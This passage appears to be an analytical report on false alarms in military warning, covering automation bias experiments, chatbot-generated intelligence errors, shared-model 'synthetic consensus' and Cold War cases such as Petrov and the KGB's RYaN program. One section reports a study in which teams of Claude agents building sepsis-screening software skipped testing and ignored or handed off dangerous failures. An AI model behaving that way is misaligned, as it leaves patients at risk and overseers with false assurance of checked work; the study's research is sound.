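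Repeated alerts wear out crews and make officers take the next one less seriously. A precaution that looks like preparation for an attack may alarm the other state, and C_F should include that harm too. The formula leaves out the option of checking first, which is often the best one. Asking where a report came from takes little effort, and the answer may move *p* well above or below the threshold.

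Copple argues that military plans should specify what to do when a warning is ambiguous, instead of waiting for certainty. She describes a meeting where American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what would count as unambiguous warning and disagreed more at the end than at the start. The threshold supports her advice to take steps that a commander can reverse the next morning much more strongly than it supports boarding another country's ship.

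### How uncertain base rates are

Nobody can measure the daily chance that one particular state will attack another, because such attacks are too rare to give a reliable rate and the states change over time. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of nuclear warning, calls such probabilities "fuzzy" when little evidence supports them. Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance of nuclear war through a false alarm at between 0.0002 and 0.07 (their 90 percent range), or between once in 5,000 years and once in 14.

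People with the same information can also disagree widely about the chance of war. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. If we spread each estimate evenly over the crisis's 13 days and treat it as the chance of an attack, an alarm from the invented model would be 43 percent likely to be true using Bundy's figure and 97 percent likely using Kennedy's lower figure.

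Analysts may not start from a base rate. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of a CIA textbook, explains that many events seem so unusual to analysts that past frequency appears irrelevant. They instead imagine how the event might come about, and judge it likely if a convincing story comes to mind easily. A fluent report from a language model gives them such a story.

Researchers who forecast armed conflict have tried to be more open about how uncertain their forecasts are. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) asked forecasting teams for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each, because a single number is least informative just before violence erupts in a place that has seen little of it. It can also be hard to tell whether a warning was false. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) points out that the risk of conflict may have been real even if no fighting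 followed. When Boko Haram retreated in northeastern Nigeria in 2015, forecasts of violence there counted as false positives, although the long-term danger remained.

The main result of the example holds despite most of this uncertainty. With a likelihood ratio of 990, an alarm is more likely true than false only if the daily chance of an attack was already above about 1 in 1,000. That would mean an attack about every three years, far more often than is realistic for most pairs of states in peacetime.

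### Errors that arrive together

The estimate of one false alarm a day from a thousand monitors assumes that each monitor errs independently. If they all use the same model and read the same posts, they may be silent for years and then all sound at once. The average is still one a day, but a thousand simultaneous alarms look like the start of a world war. In the Port Sorrel case, the film slogan and the solar storm could have reached every monitored port on the same evening. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that three AI agents that share a model family or a collection of documents may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

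Missile warning systems use sensors that work on different physical principles to try to avoid shared errors. A satellite detects the heat of a launch and a radar detects the missile in flight, so sunlight on a cloud might cause a false alarm from the satellite but not the radar. If each gave a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days without an attack, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one such day in a million. This protection weakens if software merges the data before anyone compares them. Jamestown's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that China's military is trying to combine data from several kinds of sensor and to react faster, and that both efforts undermine the requirement for two separate kinds of evidence.

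### An adversary that adapts

Bayes' rule uses how often a sign appears before an attack and how often it appears on quiet days. An adversary can change both. Egypt's yearly exercises before 1973 made troops near the Suez Canal in October almost as likely without an attack as with one, so the likelihood ratio of that sign fell toward 1.

Egypt also changed how it planned to attack. Its doctrine called for opening a war by bombing enemy airfields, so the head of Israeli military intelligence watched Egyptian air bases for preparations, according to Copple. He believed the Egyptian air force would not be ready until winter at the earliest. But Egypt had concluded that Israel's air defenses were too strong and decided to send ground forces across the canal first. The quiet at the airfields was therefore evidence only against the kind of attack Egypt had already given up, although it seemed to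 be strong evidence of peace.

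## Why do analysts and commanders believe a false alarm?

Because attacks are rare, officers should doubt most warnings of one, but people rarely work out the odds. They ask whether the source is usually reliable and whether others agree, and a false alarm that has passed through software can seem to meet both tests.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing about a real threat because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people dismiss a machine's correct advice and rely on their own judgment. An averse officer might ignore a true warning, or insist that an aircraft is hostile when the software has correctly labeled it harmless.

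### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how much people rely on AI in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the person could change their own. Horowitz and Kahn described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They randomized whether its advice was right.

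People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, those with a moderate background in AI changed most often:

| Background in AI | Changed answer, lowest level | Changed answer, peak | Changed answer, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI products) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
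| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round right were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. They did so 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every round wrong. People followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

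The table counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so it measures reliance rather than error. The results for the highest level of knowledge come from only 25 of the 9,000 people, those who answered both quiz questions correctly.

Horowitz and Kahn defend recruiting participants from the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this job in a real military, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. That is debatable, because soldiers train for such tasks and know that a mistake could kill someone. The participants also saw each aircraft and gave an answer before receiving any advice. An analyst who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying may have no opinion yet, and the commander who reads the resulting report may never see the manifest, so both would find it harder than the participants did to reject a wrong answer.

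### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to answer correctly, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9 percent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the others, as estimated with a statistical model.

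The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when it was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in training, while the comparison group made almost no distinction.

Military training, which at West Point includes lessons on AI, may explain the results, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the test.

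Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 45 percent of trials in both groups. This figure is probably much too high. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and 44 percent of those rounds included AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, where keeping the answer doesn't indicate distrust.

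### When the adviser is a chatbot

The adviser in these experiments only named a side, whereas a chatbot can give reasons and answer objections. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes two studies of chatbot users. In January 2026, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on a model's judgment even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that a popular chatbot's normal way of talking to users had much the same effect as showing them evidence for what they already believed. Users became more confident but got no closer to the truth.

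The Princeton result is worrying because an analyst who already suspects a ship of carrying nuclear equipment may treat a chatbot's agreement as a second opinion. Defense One does not say that either study tested intelligence analysts or officers. Their training in weighing sources might protect them, as training may have protected the cadets. A former senior military official who had worked to deploy AI in combat told Defense One that, given the rush, the Pentagon may not have put measures in place to monitor the effects on users.

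More accurate models may make errors rarer but harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked a chatbot's answers fifty times and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one, especially if a supervisor is waiting.

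### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed it was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew accepted the software's wrong answer, which looks like a clear case of automation bias, but carelessness alone does not explain it. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. An established practice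 of defaulting to the automated settings made the failures worse.

The people who decide how much authority to give a machine share responsibility when a crew believes its false alarm, so it is unfair to blame only the crew. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior leaders rather than with the individual operator's bias.

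### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly labeled the plane as civilian, but crew members under extreme stress dismissed the label and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

That is somewhat stronger than what the US Navy's investigation found. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but a person had to read the data and draw the conclusion. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, and they took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew expected an air attack.

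Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do, but the crew may have misread the data without distrusting the system. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem in their experiment, where a person who ignores the AI's advice may distrust it or may just be confident in their first answer. Aegis also made the data harder to interpret because its displays gave the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. An operator had to compare one reading with the next in the middle of a battle.

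The crew that shot down Flight 655 might have held fire if they had trusted their system more, but the crew that shot down the Tornado may have trusted theirs too much. Telling all crews to trust software more, or less, would therefore have made one of these disasters more likely. Crews need to know which of a system's outputs are reliable and under what conditions.

People still tend to look for a single culprit. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many critics first blamed AI for the 2026 American strike on the school in Minab, but its sources blamed people. The Patriot case suggests that both can be at fault, since people choose the software, write the procedures and decide how much time to allow for checking.

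### How a doubtful answer gains authority

Unlike a Patriot operator, who knows that a machine produced the label on the screen, the reader of an intelligence report may not know that a chatbot produced its main finding. This seems to have happened with the Chinese ship in 2026.

Suppose a chatbot tells an analyst that a shipment "may include" parts for a missile. The analyst can see the question that led to this answer, rephrase it and open the source documents. When the analyst turns the answer into a standard report, the question is left out. The finding now has a heading, a date and perhaps a confidence level, which usually mean that a trained person has weighed the evidence. A staff officer then copies one sentence into a briefing for a commander and leaves out "may". The commander has less material to check than either of them had and more reason to assume that others have checked the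 claim, although nobody has added any evidence since the chatbot's first answer.

Language models also remove clues about the author that readers used to get from the writing. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on the subject, told Defense One that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". A supervisor can often tell from the prose whether a specialist or a newcomer wrote a paragraph, but if both used the same model, their paragraphs may look equally expert.

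A precise number can make a weak judgment seem similarly authoritative. In a TIME opinion piece, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (November 8, 2026), Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may return leaders' own assumptions to them as objective analysis. She gives an example from 2011, when President Obama's advisers looked at much the same intelligence about a compound in Pakistan and disagreed about how likely Osama bin Laden was to be there. She imagines an AI system combining their views into a probability of 63.7 percent. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarizes the example without naming her.

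Combining estimates can be reasonable, since the average of several informed guesses is often better than most of the individual ones. But the decimal place in 63.7 implies more precision than the evidence could support, and a single figure hides the disagreement. Obama could ask a doubtful adviser which piece of evidence seemed weak, but he could not have learned that from the combined number.

### Agreement between agencies that use the same model

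An official who doubts a report often asks whether another agency agrees. Yarhi-Milo argues that this check may soon be much less useful. She expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services to rely on the same underlying models, built from overlapping data. Their reports could then agree because the agencies share a tool and its sources, which she calls "synthetic consensus".

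For example, three agencies might each use the same model to translate an ambiguous intercept. If the model tends to mistranslate one slang word as "launch", all three could receive the same wrong translation. Each would publish it under its own name, and an official who read all three reports would see what looked like independent corroboration. The second and third reports should hardly change the official's estimate, because they repeat the same evidence, but the official couldn't tell from the reports that the translations came from the same model.

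The danger also exists without AI when agencies share sources. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several American intelligence reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories relied on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. A shared model can cause the same problem even when agencies have different sources, because it may misread every source in the same way.

There is little public evidence of how common this is. Yarhi-Milo is making a prediction, and for now different parts of the US government use different AI tools, according to Outlook India. But tools with different names can run on the same commercial model. An official who wanted to know whether two reports were independent would have to ask which model and which documents each was based on.

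### Time pressure and younger analysts

Analysts have less time to check findings during a war. The former military official who spoke to Defense One said that about two weeks into a conflict, a force has usually worked through its prepared list of targets and commanders begin to demand new ones. An analyst under that pressure may pass on a doubtful finding instead of questioning it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants relied more on their adviser when the task was harder. They changed their answers about 3 or 4 percentage points more often in rounds that gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft.

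AI could in principle ease the pressure, because a tool that summarizes documents in a minute leaves an analyst more time to read the important ones. After a workshop on AI in crises, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that AI might even slow decisions down. But armed forces can also use the time saved to produce more reports or employ fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The smaller team is far cheaper, but it has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

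Outlook India reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts in particular tend to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. Their account fits the finding that people moderately familiar with AI tend to rely on it more heavily.

Youth alone is a poor explanation, though. Age made almost no difference to how often people changed their answers in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, and the West Point cadets, who were about 22, did better than other people their age. The survey was in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so analysts who have since grown used to asking one may behave differently. Still, inexperience seems a more likely cause than age. People who did badly in the practice rounds relied more on the AI, and a junior analyst who knows little about centrifuges is in a similar position when a chatbot identifies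 one.

### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

When a report passes through many analysts, editors and commanders, each can assume that checking it is someone else's job, even though together they should have many chances to catch an error. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

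Teams of AI agents can behave in the same way. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for the software to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

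With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 for the two least capable. Greater capability did not always widen the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

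To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the records of each run of the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous failures. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some ignored it or left it to another agent. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for differences in testing, finding failures and trying to fix them. On the news task, these behaviors explained much less of the gap.

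Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the finished product's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the written requirements worked mainly by making the agents more cautious, because the document on its own did not lead them to test more.

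The study tested only Claude models, and none of its tasks involved intelligence. The sepsis program's failures were missed cases rather than false alarms. The study is still relevant to armed forces that plan to have several agents collect, interpret and write up intelligence. If each agent checks only its own part, a false claim could enter at the first step and reach the final report without any agent comparing it with the original intercept. A human reviewer at the end might also miss it if the report suggests that the agents have checked one another's work.

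## What stopped earlier false alarms from leading to war?

In the best-documented nuclear false alarms, officers had at least a few minutes to check the warning against independent evidence, usually from a separate sensor. Some warnings also looked wrong because they showed too few missiles or numbers that kept changing. The Soviet Union had much weaker checks on RYaN, a 1980s intelligence program to detect signs of a coming attack, such as blood drives and full parking lots. RYaN is the closest precedent for software that mistakes unrelated posts for preparation for war.

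| Alarm | False signal | Cause | Time available | Who doubted it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | Practice data in the live system | About 30 minutes, less for missiles from submarines | Command posts; satellites and radars showed nothing |
| United States, June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty chip | The same | Command posts; no sensor agreed and the numbers made no sense |
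| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Five American missiles | Probably sunlight on high clouds | At most 25 minutes | The duty officer; the attack was too small |
| Russia, January 1995 | A missile rising off Norway | A research rocket | Perhaps 10 minutes | Russian officers; its path led away from Russia |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | A phone alert about an incoming missile | A worker mistook a drill for an attack | About 20 minutes | The US military; its sensors showed no launch |

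### Practice data and a faulty chip

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. Someone had accidentally put a practice attack into the live computer system at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command. In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was imaginary. But satellites and radars also sent data straight to other command posts, and within about a minute officers noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, while working radars detected none. The officers ruled the attack false in less than six minutes. Fighters and the president's airborne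 command post took off during the alarm, but no nuclear-armed aircraft prepared to fly.

Brown assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had removed the risk of a repeat. He was probably too confident, because the Pentagon's investigator could never reproduce the failure, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* notes that NORAD later built a separate site for testing software.

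The next alarms came from the equipment that sent NORAD's findings to other command posts. NORAD constantly sent a test message to check that the lines worked, using the same format as a real attack report but with zeros for the missile counts. In 1980 a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, as Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

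At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

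The procedures continued after everyone had stopped believing the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. As part of the response, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off, although NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer intended the conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew the alarm was false. That is a generous reading, since an ordinary call could have informed them without launching an aircraft.

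Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. Some bomber crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD had changed its software after June 3 to recognize the error, but the software did not detect it immediately, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

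Until then, NORAD's staff could not see what their own equipment was sending to the other command posts. They added a display that showed it and took the missile counts out of the test message. Strategic Air Command's duty officer could already see both NORAD's figures and the direct sensor data, and the command told him to compare them, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

### Five missiles in September 1983

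On September 26, 1983, computers at a secret command center outside Moscow reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recalled being in shock for 15 seconds, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. He then reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also had little faith in the satellite system, which was about a year old. If he had reported the warning as real, his superiors would have told the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

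Petrov was lucky that the Soviet satellites reported so few launches, because the small number was his best reason to doubt the warning. In 1979, the practice data had shown the kind of mass attack that American officers expected, so its size gave them no reason for doubt.

Petrov made his judgment when relations with Washington were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board on September 1. Yet the General Staff accepted his judgment immediately, as the historian Simon Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect an attack, because frightened men would have questioned Petrov's decision. The commanders may also have known how unreliable their new satellites were, and Miles sees the episode as a sign of limited confidence in Soviet technology.

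### The Norwegian rocket and the Hawaii alert

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, and the briefcase he could use to order a nuclear strike was activated for the first time in a real alert. After several minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

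Relations with Washington were far better than in 1983 and, as in 1983, a war was unlikely to begin with a single missile. RSIS uses this case and Petrov's to argue that time to reassess a warning can be strategically important. The radar crews needed that time because the date of a research launch had not reached them.

There was little danger that the United States would retaliate over the false missile alert in Hawaii on January 13, 2018. The alert went to the public instead of to people who could order a strike, and the US military had its own sensors and did not rely on the state's alert. A state emergency worker had mistaken a drill for a real attack and sent a warning to phones across the islands. Miller recounts in *Live Tweeting Nuclear War* that residents waited 38 minutes for an official correction, much longer than a missile from North Korea would have taken to arrive. Many people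 first learned the truth from a tweet by Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard, so social media worked as a check on an official false alarm.

### Blood drives, parking lots and museum closures

RYaN, short for the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet attempt to detect an attack while the enemy was still preparing it. The Soviet commanders of the early 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise invasion in 1941 and worried that new American missiles could destroy much of their arsenal in a first strike. Miles tentatively dates the program's official start to a meeting of Warsaw Pact intelligence chiefs in May 1982. In February 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent instructions and a list of warning signs to some of its posts abroad.

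The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists the signs in detail. Many were military, such as bombers loading nuclear weapons or submarines leaving port in a hurry. KGB officers were also to look for signs in ordinary life, such as mass campaigns to collect blood, especially in suburbs and rural areas, and an unusual number of official cars at the White House. They were to note former presidents arriving in Washington, officials suddenly leaving receptions, banks moving money to Switzerland and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. The catalogue also lists employees working in the evening, on Sundays and on holidays, but it does not mention the lit office windows that spies often count in popular accounts.

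Most of the civilian signs have common harmless causes, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. They also tend to appear together. A hurricane could bring emergency meetings, appeals for blood, new stocks of food and water, and traffic on evacuation routes, all of which the KGB listed as signs of civil defense. A domestic scandal could keep White House staff at work on a Sunday, fill the parking lot, and lead the president to cancel trips and meet reporters less often. An analyst who treated each sign as separate evidence would count the same hurricane or scandal four times.

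The number of indicators made false alarms more likely. The catalogue had 292, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, although Miles writes that the list was not final until 1986. If each indicator had only a 1 percent chance of appearing on a quiet day, an average of about three would appear each quiet day.

The KGB also made some signs nearly impossible to explain away. Its catalogue warns that large museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", and that NATO might keep troops in the field under the pretext of an exercise. An officer who learned that a museum was closed for roof repairs could then count the repairs as evidence of a planned attack. Such suspicion is sometimes justified, since Egypt did use an exercise as cover in 1973, but it leaves an officer with no way to clear the alarm.

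KGB specialists knew about some of these problems. In August 1984 they briefed the Stasi, the East German security service, whose foreign intelligence chief recorded the meeting in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). General Shapkin of the KGB warned against being misled by a large number of indicators. He said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always ready to fire, so a real attack might produce few of the listed signs. He wanted to keep only the signs that an attacker could not avoid producing. Obtaining the enemy's actual plans was better still, and the KGB was to use indicators where it could not get them.

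### The computer model

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the government released in 2015, gives the most detailed description of RYaN's computer. According to the board's sources, the KGB built a model with 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The KGB considered 60 safe and 70 comfortable. If the score fell below 40, the KGB would tell the country's leaders that it could no longer guarantee their security. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

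This score measured relative strength. It could fall when the United States deployed a new missile, and presumably also when the Soviet economy did badly, since the data included the state budget and currency reserves. The model was probably right about Soviet weakness. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to reach their wartime objectives. But a country can be vulnerable for years without anyone planning to attack it, so a fall in the score did not mean that Washington had decided to attack.

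The board thought the model might have appealed to Soviet leaders because it put a confusing situation into numbers and most of them had trained as engineers. The board also reported a claim, partly blacked out in the public version, that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score falling below 40. But it found no sign that the Soviet military had tied its plans to the score, and it concluded that the model's influence on the Politburo, the top Soviet policymaking body, was "not clear".

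Miles describes a much less finished system. Documents from 1983 describe RYaN as a research project on computers in intelligence analysis, run by a KGB institute rather than an operational department. In early October 1983, Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about it had not yet been made. Miles may be describing an unfinished system for combining daily indicators, and the advisory board a working model of the balance of power that was part of the same effort. If so, the KGB had a numerical measure of Soviet weakness in 1983 but no reliable program for deciding whether an attack was coming.

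### Reports that their authors did not believe

The best-known account of RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He recalled that posts abroad had to report alarming information even when their officers doubted it. According to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, some of his documents reached the public only in English translation, but KGB annual reports and archives in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria help support his account.

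The requirement made the reports that reached Moscow less reliable. Suppose an officer in London sees many cars outside a ministry and assumes that the staff are working on the budget. He reports the cars because headquarters has asked for such sightings, but leaves out his explanation. An officer in Bonn reports a canceled trip in the same way. Headquarters now has reports of possible war preparations from two capitals, although neither officer believes there is a threat. If it then asks for closer surveillance, it will receive more such reports. The advisory board believed that leaders' anxiety and alarming reports had reinforced each other in this way.

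According to the Stasi note, KGB headquarters took the sensible precaution of not giving officers abroad the full list of indicators, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid stock phrases in their reports. Instead, it gave each officer a smaller task based on the list. But officers still had to cover RYaN in their monthly reports, so those with nothing significant to report had a reason to include trivial details such as the parking lot. CIA historian Benjamin Fischer concluded in *A Cold War Conundrum* that the KGB had abandoned caution and proper methods in this work.

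Doubts among more senior officials may have limited the damage. Wolf, the East German intelligence chief, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". A senior party official, Vadim Zagladin, said that American computers had mistaken geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks and that Soviet computers deserved similar skepticism. RYaN's demand for signs of attack resembles the instruction in the Port Sorrel example, which told a language model to summarize evidence of an attack. However, the model has no colleagues like those in London who privately thought the exercise was silly.

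### Did Moscow nearly attack in November 1983?

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters practiced the move from conventional to nuclear war. Gordievsky later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that a KGB telegram on November 8 or 9 had reported an alert at American bases. Many books repeat the claim that the Soviet Union prepared to strike first. The dispute is partly about RYaN, because Gordievsky and the advisory board believed its reports had added to the alarm.

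The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It concluded that important Soviet leaders truly feared an American first strike and that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert during the exercise. In 1984, American intelligence agencies had told the president that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The board rejected that judgment and wrote that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". When the report came out, the National Security Archive (2015) said it showed that the war scare was real.

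Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw some of the evidence at the time. Soviet flights had stopped for a week, and a photograph from November 9 showed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Perroots advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought his advice was right, but it also thought he and his colleagues had acted on instinct because nobody had told them how worried Moscow might be.

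Miles argues there was no crisis over Able Archer. He found East German and Czechoslovak reports that described the exercise accurately and without alarm. The East Germans knew the exercise's script in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparation for war. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to fire. The Politburo discussed domestic business on November 15, at its first meeting after the exercise. The alert at Soviet bases ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders would probably have kept the alert in place if they had expected a disguised attack.

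He also questions Gordievsky's telegram, which no one has found in the archives. He notes that many later accounts rely on Gordievsky, directly or indirectly, so they do not corroborate him. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, reached a similar conclusion from Stasi files, calling the view that RYaN was central to the crisis "probably wrong".

Miles has the stronger case on whether Moscow came close to attacking. The board, which had few Soviet sources, itself wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about the exercise. But Miles cannot rule out serious fear in some parts of the Soviet system. The KGB's archives are largely closed, and retired generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. Andropov was too ill to attend Politburo meetings, though his guards said he received no emergency visits.

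The board's advice is useful whoever is right about 1983. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible interpretation, estimate how likely it was and say how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts could reasonably have thought that Soviet fear was mostly propaganda, but they should still have told the president that the less likely explanation, that the fear was real, was far more dangerous to ignore.

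### Robust safeguards or lucky survivors?

Brown told Carter that in 1979 the system had corrected its errors before they could spread. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized the false data and prevented any irreversible step. On this view, each alarm showed that the safeguards worked.

The main objection is that historians can study only alarms that did not end in catastrophe. Suppose there have been five serious alarms. If each had a 1 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all five is 0.99^5, or about 95 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. Five peaceful outcomes are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the safer system as with one ten times as dangerous, so they are very weak evidence that the safeguards are good.

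The evidence may be weaker still. If a nuclear war would have left nobody to study it, historians would find five peaceful outcomes no matter how dangerous the alarms had been. This argument has limits, because many nuclear wars would leave some historians alive. But it is a good reason to look at how far each alarm got, as well as how it ended.

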